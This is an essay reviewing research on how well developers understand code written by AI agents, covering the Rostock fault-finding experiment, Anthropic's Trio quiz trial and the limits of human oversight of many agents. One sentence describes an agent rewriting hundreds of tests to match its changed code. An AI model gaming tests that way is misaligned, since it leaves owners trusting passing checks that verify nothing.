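# Do people understand the AI-written code they own? How comprehension can be measured, and how many agents one person can supervise

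## What it means to understand and to own AI-written code

A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human input. Software companies now leave much of their programming to such agents, but people are still responsible for the result. The owner of a piece of code is the person or team that approves it, maintains it and must respond when it fails. Comprehension is how well a person can work out what code does and why, judged against a task they must do with it. Before agents, a team gained some comprehension because one of its members had to write the code. When an agent writes it, the owner's understanding depends on what they do afterwards, mostly reading and testing.

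### The path of a code change

A programming team keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that also holds the history of every change. Suppose a public library wants its lending system to charge fees for overdue books. A developer describes the feature to an agent in a few sentences. The agent searches the repository for the relevant code, edits files, runs the tests (small programs that check whether the code gives the expected results) and repeats this until the tests pass. It then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the team can inspect before they take effect. A reviewer reads the changed lines and either asks for corrections or approves them. Merging puts the changes into the main version, which librarians and borrowers use. All later work on the code is maintenance, which can go on for years.

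At review, the owner has to predict what the code will do in cases the tests leave out, and notice any faults. Merging requires no further skill, only the willingness to answer for that judgement. The owner has to do more after the merge. When a borrower complains about a wrong fee, the owner must trace the error to the faulty line. When the library changes its rules, the owner must change the code without breaking something else, and when a new colleague asks why the fee stops at a certain amount, the owner should be able to explain. Most of this work is reading and thinking. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) cites studies in which comprehension took up about 52 to 70 percent of the time developers spent maintaining and extending software.

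Code review used to teach engineers as well as filter out bad code. Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt* that reviewers had to follow the reasoning in a colleague's pull request, and that this spread knowledge of the system among its maintainers. Senior engineers could keep up because they read code faster than juniors wrote it. With an agent, a junior can produce code faster than a senior can check it critically, and the code is tidy and well formatted, which reviewers used to take as a sign of care. Osmani concludes that a team can no longer assume that reviewed code is understood code. He is a practitioner arguing from experience, so he makes the mechanism plausible without showing how common it is. His point about tests is firmer because it is nearly a matter of logic that nobody can write a test for a behaviour nobody has thought of. An agent may also change how the code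 behaves and rewrite hundreds of tests to match, in which case a full set of passing tests shows only that the code and the tests agree with each other.

### Ten lines of code

The fee rule might come back from the agent like this, in the programming language Python, with all amounts in cents:

```python
def late_fee(days_late, price):
    grace = 3
    if days_late <= grace:
        return 0
    fee = 0
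    for day in range(days_late - grace):
        fee = fee + 25
        if fee >= price:
            return price
    return fee
```

A borrower gets three free days, then pays 25 cents a day, and never pays more than the price of the book. The function returns 50 cents for a book five days late and twenty dollars for a twenty-dollar book a year late.

People can read such code by combining single statements into larger units until the whole makes sense, or by first guessing its purpose, perhaps from the name `late_fee`, and then looking for lines that confirm the guess. According to Qiao and colleagues, novices mostly start from the individual statements, while experienced developers recognise familiar patterns and more often start from a guess.

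*Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations in Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, by the psychologist Nancy Pennington (1986), reports two experiments on what readers understand from a program. Pennington separated several kinds of information in a program text. One is the order in which statements run. In the book-fee example, the code exits at once if the book is within the free days, and otherwise runs the loop once for each day that costs money. Another is how each value changes, such as `fee`, which starts at zero and grows by 25. Two more are the conditions under which a given thing happens and the goals the program serves. Pennington tested eighty professional programmers on short pieces of code in COBOL and Fortran. They got 15 percent of the questions about single operations wrong, 21 percent of those about running order, and 34 percent of those about what the program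 accomplished.

She then invited back forty of the eighty, the best and the worst scorers, and gave them a 200-line program that a Chicago firm used to keep track of cable space in buildings. They studied it for 45 minutes and had half an hour to modify it. After the study period they again knew the running order best. After the modification they did better on goals and data flow, and worse on running order. Pennington suggested that a programmer builds one model of the program text, made of loops, files and searches, and another of the problem the program solves, made of cables and the space they take up. The second model formed late, only after long involvement with the program. She called this explanation speculative, and languages that spell out procedures step by step may have pushed her programmers towards running order. Still, her subjects needed more than an hour and a real task to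 build the second model, while a reviewer may spend ten minutes on a pull request.

A reader with only a model of the text of `late_fee` can recite the loop, but one who also thinks about borrowers and books may wonder what happens when a donated book has no price in the catalogue. If the system stores that price as zero, the first pass through the loop raises the fee to 25, which is more than the price, so the function returns the price of zero and borrowers are never charged for keeping the book.

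The ten lines don't show whether that is a mistake. The computer scientist Peter Naur offered an explanation in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Programmers who have the theory of a program can match each part of it to the part of the world it deals with, explain why each part is as it is, and respond to a request for change with a modification that fits the existing design.

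In the library example, the theory covers the donated books and the reason for the number three. Perhaps staff leave the return box unopened over long weekends, so a book returned on time can look three days late. An owner who knows this also knows what to do with the number when staff start emptying the box daily. If the library then decides not to charge for days when it is closed, the function can't identify Sundays, because it receives only a count of days. A developer in a hurry might subtract one day in seven inside the function and still pass the tests. Someone with the theory would see that the rest of the system has to supply dates.

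Naur's chief evidence came from a project on a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group wanted to extend a compiler that another group had written. It had the annotated program text, written records of the design discussions and access to the authors. In several major cases, it proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the design, although the documentation discussed them at length. The authors spotted these cases at once and offered simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the authors' help. After about ten years, its original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless. Naur inferred that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs, and that nobody can revive it from documents alone. He advised new teams to discard the old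 text and solve the problem afresh.

Naur's evidence is too limited to show that such a revival is "strictly impossible", as he put it, since it consists of two projects that he knew at first hand or from people who worked on them. In little more than an hour, with minimal documentation, the programmers in Pennington's study formed at least a partial idea of a stranger's program, and many of them finished the modification. But she asked them what the program did, not why it had been built that way, and those reasons are a large part of what Naur thought documents fail to convey.

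The question "does she understand the code?" has no single answer, because there are so many things to know about the ten lines. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, found that researchers had run experiments on comprehension for decades but hardly ever defined it. He describes it as a person's "degree of accomplishment in inferring the meaning of source code", and judges that degree against the person's goal. On this view, more comprehension is not always better, and a developer looking for one fault needs to understand different things from a developer about to rewrite the whole module. The meaning includes what the code does, what it should do, and what its author intended. For the donated book, the code charges nothing, and the library's rules determine whether that is correct.

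What counts as a good test also depends on the goal. If `days_late - grace` in the loop becomes `days_late`, a borrower who is four days late owes a dollar instead of 25 cents. Only a reader who knows that the library wants the free days to stay free will call that a fault. Changing `<=` to `<` makes no difference, because on the third day the loop runs zero times and the fee stays at zero. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) plant small faults like this, called mutations, to compare how well developers know code they wrote and code they generated.

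### No author to ask

The author's intention is hard to identify when the author is an agent. The human intention is whatever the developer put into the request, which probably did not mention donated books.

Owners have always had to maintain other people's code, and inherited code can be just as opaque as AI-written code when its authors are long gone. But someone once held a theory of the inherited code, and traces of that theory may survive in notes or in a former colleague's memory. If the person who wrote it is still a colleague, they can answer questions. With AI-written code, there may never have been such a person. In Naur's terms, a program that an agent wrote and nobody worked through has never been alive. Oertel and colleagues explain that developers who write code themselves can later compare it with what they remember writing and why. Developers who prompt an agent, judge the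 output and integrate it do less of the construction or none of it. They may come away with a less complete mental model, and can lack understanding of code they produced the same afternoon.

Owners can ask the agent about the code or read the log of its session. In *Cognitive Tours*, the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey (2026) argues that developers who have all of this still struggle to keep control of their systems, partly because the reasons for a decision, and above all the ideas somebody rejected, often appear nowhere in the code. In one evening of AI-assisted work, she saved more than twenty changes to a tool she was building, including a separate site and database for each team in her course. The next day, an AI check of the new work against her notes showed that this contradicted a written design decision that was still marked as in force. A collaborator who joined that day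 would have read in the notes the opposite of what the code did. This is one evening's experience of one developer, who was building a tool to address exactly this problem. An AI system caught the contradiction, so an agent can evidently help an owner find out what nobody has written down, although Storey still had to supply the reason.

### Libraries and compilers

Developers have never read most of the code they depend on. The function above uses `range`, which comes with Python, and few of the people who use it have looked at how it works. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, largely accepts that shipping code without understanding it is not new. Developers have long built on libraries (ready-made code for others to use) that they did not fully understand, and pasted in solutions from web forums without understanding them. No single developer understands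 the whole of a large system. But she thinks the gap between the code and developers' understanding of it can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

The comparison with software libraries holds for code behind a stable and well-described boundary. A programmer can use `range` safely by knowing only what it produces, including that a negative number gives an empty loop. Many other programs use it every day, and someone else fixes its bugs. AI-written code can be treated almost the same way if its job is narrow, its results are easy to check, and the rest of the system interacts with it in only a few places. A converter between two file formats might qualify, and its owner should not have to know every line. `late_fee` is short but does not qualify, because it contains the lending library's own rules, no other users will encounter the problem with donated books first, and it has no outside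 maintainer.

A request in English leaves far more undecided than source code does, so the fact that hardly anybody reads a compiler's output doesn't show that owners can leave an agent's code unread. Source code settles what a program must do, and two correct compilers turn it into programs that behave alike, except in a few cases that the language leaves open. Osmani observes that two engineers who work from the same specification will build systems that differ in many visible ways without either being wrong. A specification exact enough to prevent this is more or less the program itself. If agents one day translated such a specification without error, owners could stop reading code, but they would have to understand the specification instead and would still face the same questions about donated books and closed days.

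### Debt in one head and debt in a team

Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts in code that save time now but make later changes harder. In the past few years, researchers and practitioners have extended the metaphor to understanding. Cognitive debt, or comprehension debt, is the gap between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it to work on it. Storey writes in a blog post that technical debt is in the code, while cognitive debt is in people.

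Technical debt and cognitive debt can occur separately. `late_fee` has almost no technical debt (its third and fourth lines are superfluous, since the loop already returns zero for a book within the free days). But if nobody at the library remembers where the number three came from, the code still has cognitive debt. Storey calls the failure to write such reasons down "intent debt".

Researchers disagree about whether the debt belongs to an individual or a team. Oertel and colleagues define it as a person's insufficient comprehension of a system for a specific task. A developer can therefore understand the system well enough to raise the daily fee to 30 cents, but not well enough to exempt the closed days. For Storey, the debt belongs to a team, whose shared understanding declines over time. Her example is a group of students in an entrepreneurship course who built a product quickly. By week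 eight, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when she talked it through with them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

A team's debt is not the sum of its members' debts. A team can be in good shape even if every member has large gaps, as long as someone understands each part and the others know whom to ask. It can also be at risk even if one member understands everything, because that member may leave. An experiment that tests developers one at a time will miss both situations.

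Some practitioners reply that this is just a new name for poor engineering, and that clear specifications, careful review and good documentation would prevent it. Storey agrees in principle, but argues that AI has made structure so easy to produce that even a disciplined team must deliberately slow down for its understanding to keep pace. Neither side gives numbers to support its view. The student team fits both explanations, since it was in a hurry and had also failed to write down its reasons.

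Further progress requires measuring comprehension, and it is an open question whether that is possible. According to Qiao and colleagues, researchers ask people to describe what a piece of code does, suggest a better name for a function, rate their own confidence, or find and repair defects. Wyrich reports that the few studies comparing common measures mostly found no correlation between them. A developer who does well on one test may therefore do poorly on another, so it matters a good deal which test resembles the work an owner has to do.

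The other open question is how many agents one person can supervise. An owner with a single agent may have time to predict, check and ask why, but it is far from obvious that an owner with twenty does. Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out, the number of machines one operator can keep working effectively. Coding agents, however, could keep working long after their owner has stopped following what they do. The owner is then accountable in name only, because they approved the code but lacked the time, knowledge or power to judge it.

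## Finding planted faults: the Rostock experiment

Researchers can imitate an owner's search for a bug by planting small faults, called mutations, in working code and timing how long a reader takes to find them. Oertel and colleagues, based mostly at the University of Rostock in Germany, tried this with three kinds of code: code that people had written themselves, code they had produced by chatting with a large language model (LLM), and code they had never seen.

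Few experiments have tested people on their own code. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, 2022) mapped 95 studies, of which seven asked participants to find a bug. Only one required code that the participants had written, and it was a field trial of a method for improving code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) suggests this gap exists because researchers have often assumed that people come to understand code by writing it.

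### One session, step by step

Thirty-five people completed the experiment, including students, academic staff and professional developers. All knew at least basic Java. Each person was given three small tasks, each calling for one method, a named block of code like `late_fee`. One removes the line break at the end of a text. Another turns a percentage into a grade. The last calculates an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order, and depends on code elsewhere in the project.

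Every participant solved one task by hand and one with the LLM chat, and only read the description of the remaining one. The pairing of tasks and conditions and their order varied between participants, which gave 36 possible sequences. In this crossover design, everyone goes through every condition, so a slow reader is slow in all three and does not distort the comparison. Participants read each description and declared themselves ready before they learned whether they could use the chat. Otherwise, people who expected help might have skimmed the description.

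The researchers also hid the purpose of the study. They told participants it was about code quality, efficiency and attitudes to LLM tools, and did not mention that a comprehension test would follow. To justify this, Oertel and colleagues cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues in which people who relied on a tool to remember things did worse on a surprise memory test, but hardly any worse if they knew about the test in advance.

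Each solution had to pass tests that the participant could not see. If it failed, the experimenter gave a hint and the participant tried again, so all the code worked when the second half of the session began. The experimenter then planted faults by hand, four in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the task the participant had only read about.

Most of the fault types can be illustrated with the library's `late_fee` function. An off-by-one fault would be `range(days_late - grace + 1)`, which charges for one day too many. A changed condition might turn `fee >= price` into `fee < price`, so the borrower would owe the full price of the book on the first chargeable day. With a changed arithmetic sign, `fee - 25`, the library would owe the borrower money. The experimenter could also swap one named category for another, such as a private customer for a business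 customer. Another type of fault alters the path through the program, for example by turning an "else if" into a plain "if", so that two rules can apply where only one should. None of the faults stopped the program from compiling.

Participants now saw the task description, an example and the damaged code, and marked the lines they thought were wrong. They had no other tools or sources. Their score was the time they took divided by the number of faults they found, so someone who found all four in two minutes scored 30 seconds per fault.

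This score combines speed and thoroughness, which is convenient but can mislead. A reader who spots one obvious fault in 20 seconds and stops gets a better score than one who finds all four in two minutes. For participants who found nothing, the researchers used their total time as the score, so giving up after one minute counts the same as finding four faults in four minutes. The share of faults found therefore helps in interpreting the times.

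### What the participants found

| Code | Faults found | Average time on the task | Seconds per fault, plain average | Seconds per fault, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 124 of 140 (88.5%) | 2 min 3 s | 37.1 | 32.5 |
| LLM-assisted | 112 of 140 (80%) | 2 min 33 s | 60.4 | 41.6 |
| Unseen | 117 of 175 (66.9%) | 4 min 8 s | 108.5 | 87.2 |

The plain and modelled averages for seconds per fault differ because a few people were very slow. Three results, one for LLM-assisted code and two for unseen code, were above 300 seconds. If three readers need 30, 30 and 240 seconds, the plain average is 100, but an average on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences, is 60. The modelled averages use a logarithmic scale and also account for the task, its position in the session, the participant's experience and skill, and each person's general pace. A fault in LLM-assisted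 code took 63 percent longer to find than one in self-written code on the plain averages and 28 percent longer on the modelled averages, which is the safer figure to quote.

The evidence for this difference is weak. Its p-value is 0.043, which means that if both kinds of code were equally easy to search, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in a hundred. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time people saved on self-written code runs from roughly 1 to 38 percent. The evidence for a gap between LLM-assisted and unseen code is much stronger (p < 0.001). People who had prompted, judged and fitted in an LLM's code needed about half as long per fault as they did in a stranger's code, so they had learned something from working with it. By the paper's estimates, unseen code took 2.68 times as long per fault as self-written code, although one sentence in the paper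 has this backwards, with self-written code taking 268 percent longer.

The chat cut average programming time from 24 minutes and 41 seconds to 14 minutes and 31 seconds. Participants then spent half a minute longer looking for faults in the LLM-assisted code than in their own. At that rate, they could have returned to the code about twenty times before using up the ten minutes they had saved. Oertel and colleagues therefore describe the cognitive debt in their setting as small and quickly repaid. But participants overlooked 28 faults in the LLM-assisted code and 16 in their own, and one overlooked fault in an invoice calculator can easily take up more than ten minutes of a company's time.

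Participants did not use the time they saved to check more carefully. Screen recordings show that 27 of the 35 ran the test suite on their LLM-assisted code, and 25 ran it on the code they had written by hand. Ten said in interviews that they had only skimmed the generated code. In an unplanned analysis, participants who kept more of the LLM's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each fault. Working this way might have slowed them down, or people who cared less about the task might have copied more and searched less.

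### What self-ratings can reveal

After programming and before the surprise test, participants rated how well they understood each of their solutions, from 1 to 5. Of the 33 people with usable answers, 18 gave both solutions the same rating, 12 rated their self-written code higher and 3 rated the LLM-assisted code higher. The median rating was 5 for both. A survey that reported only the median would have missed a difference that appeared in the test minutes later.

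The scale's upper limit was part of the problem. Twenty-four people gave their own code the top rating of 5, and seventeen gave it to the LLM-assisted code. Someone who has already given one solution a 5 can't show that they know the other even better.

Still, each additional rating point went with 19.6 percent less time per fault (p = 0.041). Balepur and colleagues also found, among 54 students who had built a small website with a coding agent or a chatbot, that the students' opinion of their own understanding correlated with their answers to questions about their code. So developers seem to have a rough sense of how well they know a piece of code.

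They may lose that sense when they have to judge a particular line. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers functions with LLM-written assertions, statements that should hold for whatever the function returns. For `late_fee`, an assertion might be that the fee never exceeds the price of the book. Some of the assertions were wrong. The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

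These findings are compatible if judging how well one understands a program is a different ability from noticing a mistake one has just made about it. The participants in Rostock rated how well they understood a whole solution, while Kaufman and Murali asked how confident people were in single judgements. A developer may know that she understands the fee rules better than the login page, yet feel no doubt when she accepts a wrong line in either. An owner approving a change needs to be able to doubt her individual judgements about it.

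Ratings also change for reasons unrelated to understanding. In a double-blind experiment, *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), developers saw a number next to each piece of code that supposedly showed how comprehensible it was. The number had a large effect on their own ratings but none on how well they answered questions. Kaufman and Murali found that a poor explanation of an assertion made people more confident than no explanation. If a developer has just read an agent's fluent summary of its changes, their rating may therefore reflect the summary as much as the code.

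The wording of a survey question matters too. At the end of the Rostock sessions, when participants knew the real purpose, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, although more than half had just rated the two solutions alike. Oertel and colleagues warn that participants may have said what they thought the experimenter wanted to hear. Participants may also have been thinking of larger projects, and some said they expected the difference to grow with task size.

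This limits what surveys of developers can establish. Ratings of specific, recent pieces of code can help a team rank them and decide which to study first. They cannot show that an owner understands the code well enough, because nobody knows what level of performance a 4 or a 5 represents. Many surveys don't ask about understanding. In a survey published in 2026 by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 96 percent of over 1,100 professional developers said they did not fully trust AI-generated code, and 48 percent said they always verified it before committing it. But a developer can verify code by running its tests and still be unable to explain it.

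### Memory or understanding?

The researchers went through the marked faults with each participant and asked whether they had remembered the original line or noticed the fault in another way. On average, participants said they had remembered the original line for 59.3 percent of the faults they found in their own code and 34.3 percent of those they found in LLM-assisted code.

A rough calculation suggests that much of the advantage of self-written code came from recall. Without the faults that participants said they remembered, about 66 faults remain in the self-written programs, of which participants found about 76 percent. About 102 remain in the LLM-assisted programs, of which they found about 72 percent. The difference shrinks from more than eight percentage points to about four. However, the calculation treats an average over participants as if it applied to all faults together, and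 people who remembered a line might have found the fault anyway.

Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that memory and comprehension both contribute to cognitive debt. That is fair for some kinds of memory, such as remembering why the library gives three free days, which is part of what Naur called the theory of the program. But a participant could also find a fault just by remembering that a `<` used to be `<=`, without thinking about what the rule means for the library. Five participants described something in between, saying they knew where the code could go wrong because they had made mistakes while writing it.

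Recall of exact lines also fades, and the test took place in the same session as the programming. Little is known about how quickly it fades. *Investigating the Impact of Forgetting in Software Development* (2022) observes that an earlier study of developers' familiarity with files relied on their own beliefs about what they had forgotten, and proposes a controlled experiment instead. An owner who has to repair a module after three months may have lost most of the advantage that programmers in Rostock got from writing the code themselves. Or they may have forgotten only the exact lines and still remember the reasons behind them, in which case a later test would measure comprehension better than an immediate one.

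*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support for timing people. The study had five experienced engineers rank eight Java methods by difficulty, then tested 14 common measures on 44 students. The time students needed to work out a method's output for a given input agreed best with the engineers' ranking, with a correlation of 0.86. Ratings of difficulty reached 0.50 to 0.64. Questions that students could answer from the form of the code alone, such as whether a certain name appears in a condition, were useless or misleading. These results support timing people on tasks that make them think through what the code does, and excluding faults they can spot by appearance. However, the study did not test fault-finding, and it compared the difficulty of different pieces of code, not how well different people understood the same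 piece.

The researchers planted a fifth fault in the unseen code so that participants could not count on a fixed number. Anyone who expected four faults and stopped there could find at most 80 percent, which may have lowered the figure of 66.9 percent. The extra fault also tends to reduce the seconds per fault, because there is more to find in the same stretch of code, so the time penalty for unseen code is if anything too small. It does not affect the comparison between self-written and LLM-assisted code, because both had four faults.

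That comparison is weakened because the experimenter who planted the faults also ran the sessions, and so knew which program was which. The researchers tried to plant similar faults in similar solutions, but the solutions differed, and it is hard to judge by eye whether faults are equally difficult. The difference was so close to the threshold that a slight bias could matter.

### A version for a large agent-written system

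The Rostock tasks were tiny, and the chat was weak by the standards of coding agents. It ran on Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, with step-by-step reasoning switched off for speed, and participants had to supply the context themselves. In ten trials before the study, the model never solved the grade calculator task on its first attempt. Participants who got that task with the chat had to work out what was wrong, and probably learned something from it. An agent that edits the files, runs the tests and corrects its own errors removes those chances to learn. But Oertel and colleagues also consider the possibility that a stronger model writes code closer to what developers expect, which would make it easier to follow. Balepur and colleagues give some reason for pessimism. In their study, which also used a small task, students whose agent edited their files knew their code less well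 than students whose chatbot only supplied snippets.

In a system of 50,000 lines, a search for four faults would mostly measure whether the owner happened to open the right file. A more realistic test would give the owner a symptom, such as a borrower being charged the same fee twice, and measure how long the owner takes to find the cause and whether the repair fits the rest of the design. The faults would have to be ones the system's own tests miss, because an agent would normally catch the others before a merge. Researchers could produce them by generating many mutations automatically and keeping those that pass all the tests but still change what the program does.

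Single-line mutations would not be enough. In a large system, two files that are each correct alone may fail together, for instance if one counts in cents and the other in dollars. Other faults are omissions, like the donated book without a price, which none of the five Rostock types would produce. Some of the code should also contain no planted fault, because a reviewer who opens a pull request doesn't know whether the code is faulty, whereas participants in Rostock knew that theirs was.

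Nobody will write 50,000 lines by hand for comparison. A team could instead spend several weeks randomly assigning changes to either a developer or an agent, then test the owners on a copy of the system. Changes that a colleague had approved could serve as the unseen code. The test should come weeks after the merge. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a paper on programmers who used GitHub Copilot in an existing codebase, also calls for delayed tests and for tasks that involve debugging or extending the code.

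The hardest decision is whether owners may use an agent during the test. Banning agents would make the test unlike the owners' job, but allowing them could mean that it measures how well the agent finds faults. Researchers could run the test both ways and, in the version with an agent, insert some wrong diagnoses to see whether owners reject them. Kaufman and Murali's participants performed at about chance on incorrect assertions, which suggests that many owners would not. An owner who finds every fault may still not know why the code was designed the way it was, so the test would also need questions about the reasons for the design. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) checks developers' explanations against the code they committed, which would cover what the code does but not why the team wanted it that way.

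Such a study would also need many more people, because changes to a real system vary much more than three one-method tasks. Even with the same tasks, halving the statistical uncertainty of the Rostock comparison would take about four times as many participants, or 140.

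## Quizzes and explanations: the Anthropic trial and later studies

To plant convincing faults, an experimenter has to know the code well. Asking people questions takes less work, and several recent experiments do that. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial from Anthropic, an AI company that sells coding agents and so had little to gain from an unfavourable result. In the trial, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then all took the same quiz.

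### Learning a new library

The library was Trio, which helps Python programs do several things at once, such as waiting for one server while reading from another. The participants wrote Python at least once a week, had tried AI coding tools and had never used Trio. Anthropic calls them mostly junior in its summary of the trial, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

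After a warm-up without AI, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Both groups had instructions, examples and web search. The AI group could also chat with GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write a complete, correct solution to either task. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also to work as fast as possible, and paid a flat fee of $150.

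The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and participants could not use AI for it. Some questions were about concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails with an unhandled error. Others showed code and asked when each of its tasks would start and finish, or what was wrong with it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code, because participants would have lost points for small syntax errors and anyone can look up syntax.

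According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the hand-coding group 67 percent. Both the paper and Anthropic's summary call this a 17 percent lower score, but the 17 is in percentage points. In relative terms, the AI group scored about a quarter lower. Other figures suggest a slightly smaller gap. The paper gives the difference between the averages as 4.15 of 27 points, which is 15.4 percentage points, and a chart in the summary puts the hand-coding group at about 65 percent. The safest estimate is a gap of 15 to 17 percentage points. That is a large effect for an hour's work (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.010). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average hand-coder did better than roughly three quarters of the AI group.

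The group with the AI assistant took about 23 minutes and the group coding by hand took about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But four of the 26 people coding by hand ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished, so the real saving was probably larger than measured.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the hand-coders got more practice at debugging. The median hand-coder ran into three errors during the tasks, against one in the AI group, and some of these errors involved concepts that the quiz covered. For instance, if a programmer calls an asynchronous function without the keyword `await`, the function never runs and Python shows a warning. Someone who has spent five minutes on that warning will recognise the mistake in a quiz. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers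 had not planned to break the results down by question type.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 members of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
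| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the hand-coders, and the other twelve averaged 33 percent. On these figures, half the AI group accounts for the whole deficit. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and a curious programmer may both ask more and remember more, so the result doesn't show that anyone who asks good questions can use AI without learning less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) raises this problem for trials of AI assistance in general, which randomise the tool people get but not how they think while using it. The groups are also tiny,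 and the 86 percent is an average of two people. Participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, which suggests that effort helps only if it involves thought.

All the questions were about Trio, so the trial does not show how well anyone understood the code they had just produced. Someone who had studied Trio's manual could have scored full marks without ever seeing a participant's program, while a participant who knew their own program thoroughly could have missed a question about a feature it barely used. In the terms used by Balepur and colleagues, the quiz tested learning, meaning skills that carry over to other work, rather than understanding, meaning the ability to reason about one's own code. Understanding does require some learning, because a developer who doesn't know how Trio handles errors can't predict what their program will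 do when a server goes down.

### Questions about people's own code

Other studies come closer to testing what an owner has to know. Balepur and colleagues asked students about websites they had just built. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarises an experiment in which 69 people, from undergraduates to working professionals, answered questions about code they had written with and without AI. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2026), some of whom wrote the literature review cited earlier, asked students about an existing program they had extended. In *Beyond the Prompt*, a study from the same university, developers explained their changes in interviews.

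| Study | People | Test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Quiz on a library they had just used | 50% with AI, 65 to 67% without | No questions about their own programs |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | 12 questions about their own website, then extending it | Agent users much worse on the questions, slightly better at extending | Comparison group also had AI |
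| Experiment in Research-Driven Engineering Leadership | 69 students, researchers and professionals | Questions about their own code | Median of 87.5% right with AI, 100% without | With AI, people had more code to answer for |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | 8 questions about a program they had extended | 48% with Copilot, 52% without (p = 0.59) | Few people, and Copilot always came second |
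| *Beyond the Prompt* | 10 experienced developers | Explanations, graded against the committed code | Test results and explanations disagreed for 2 of 10 | Nobody worked without an agent |

Balepur and colleagues had their students program a game similar to noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. One group used an agent that edited their files and let them accept or reject each edit. The other group used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave at most five lines of generic example code at a time, so they had to write most of the program themselves. Afterwards, a language model filled in question templates with parts of each student's program. Six of the twelve questions tested recall, such as which function names appeared in the program or which of two equivalent snippets was the student's. The other six showed a snippet and asked what it was for, or how a specific change to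 it would affect the website.

Students who had used the agent did worse on every kind of question except those about the effect of a change. This exception matters because owners who maintain code have to answer such questions all the time. The result may mean that people who never wrote a line can't recognise it later but can still reason about it when they see it. But the questions about purpose also showed the code, and agent users did worse on those. Each student answered at most three questions about changes, so the study could also have missed a real difference.

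The students then had 20 minutes to extend their programs, for instance by adding a reset button, with access only to the restricted chatbot. The agent users did slightly better, but they had started from more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that, the students who had written their own code did better. A team that checked only whether the next feature worked would have missed this difference.

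The experiment in the newsletter does have a condition without AI. The odds ratio for a correct answer with AI versus without it was 0.58, so someone who would get 90 percent of the answers right without AI would get about 84 percent right with it. The loss was statistically significant for open questions, such as why the person had implemented something in a certain way, but not for closed questions about where the code does something.

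But participants also completed more of their task with AI, a median of 84 percent compared with 35 percent without it. Someone who has written only a third of a program has fewer decisions to explain, and probably made each of them deliberately. On one task, writing a set of tests from scratch, median completeness rose from 42.5 to 100 percent with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 100 to 67 percent. The drop could mean that participants relied on the AI instead of thinking the work through, or just that there was more code to ask about. The newsletter is also a second-hand account, and leaves out who wrote the questions and who graded the open answers.

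Qiao and colleagues tested students' understanding of existing code that neither the students nor the AI had written. The students added two features to a 3,818-line sports web application, the first without Copilot and the second with it. The questions covered the code around the new feature. One asked which files a developer would have to change to add an error message, and another asked how the application would behave if someone removed a certain block of code. With Copilot, students passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it, but their comprehension scores hardly changed.

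Copilot may still have reduced comprehension. With 15 people and widely varying scores, the study could easily have missed a gap of ten percentage points. Students always used Copilot second, so by then they already knew the application, had taken one comprehension test and could expect another. These advantages should have raised their scores with Copilot, though tiredness could have lowered them. One student passed nine tests with Copilot but got no points for predicting what would happen if code were removed. Qiao and colleagues also cite a similar result from Alakmeh and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Storey. Developers who modified an unfamiliar web application understood it about equally well with and without AI, although their task results differed.

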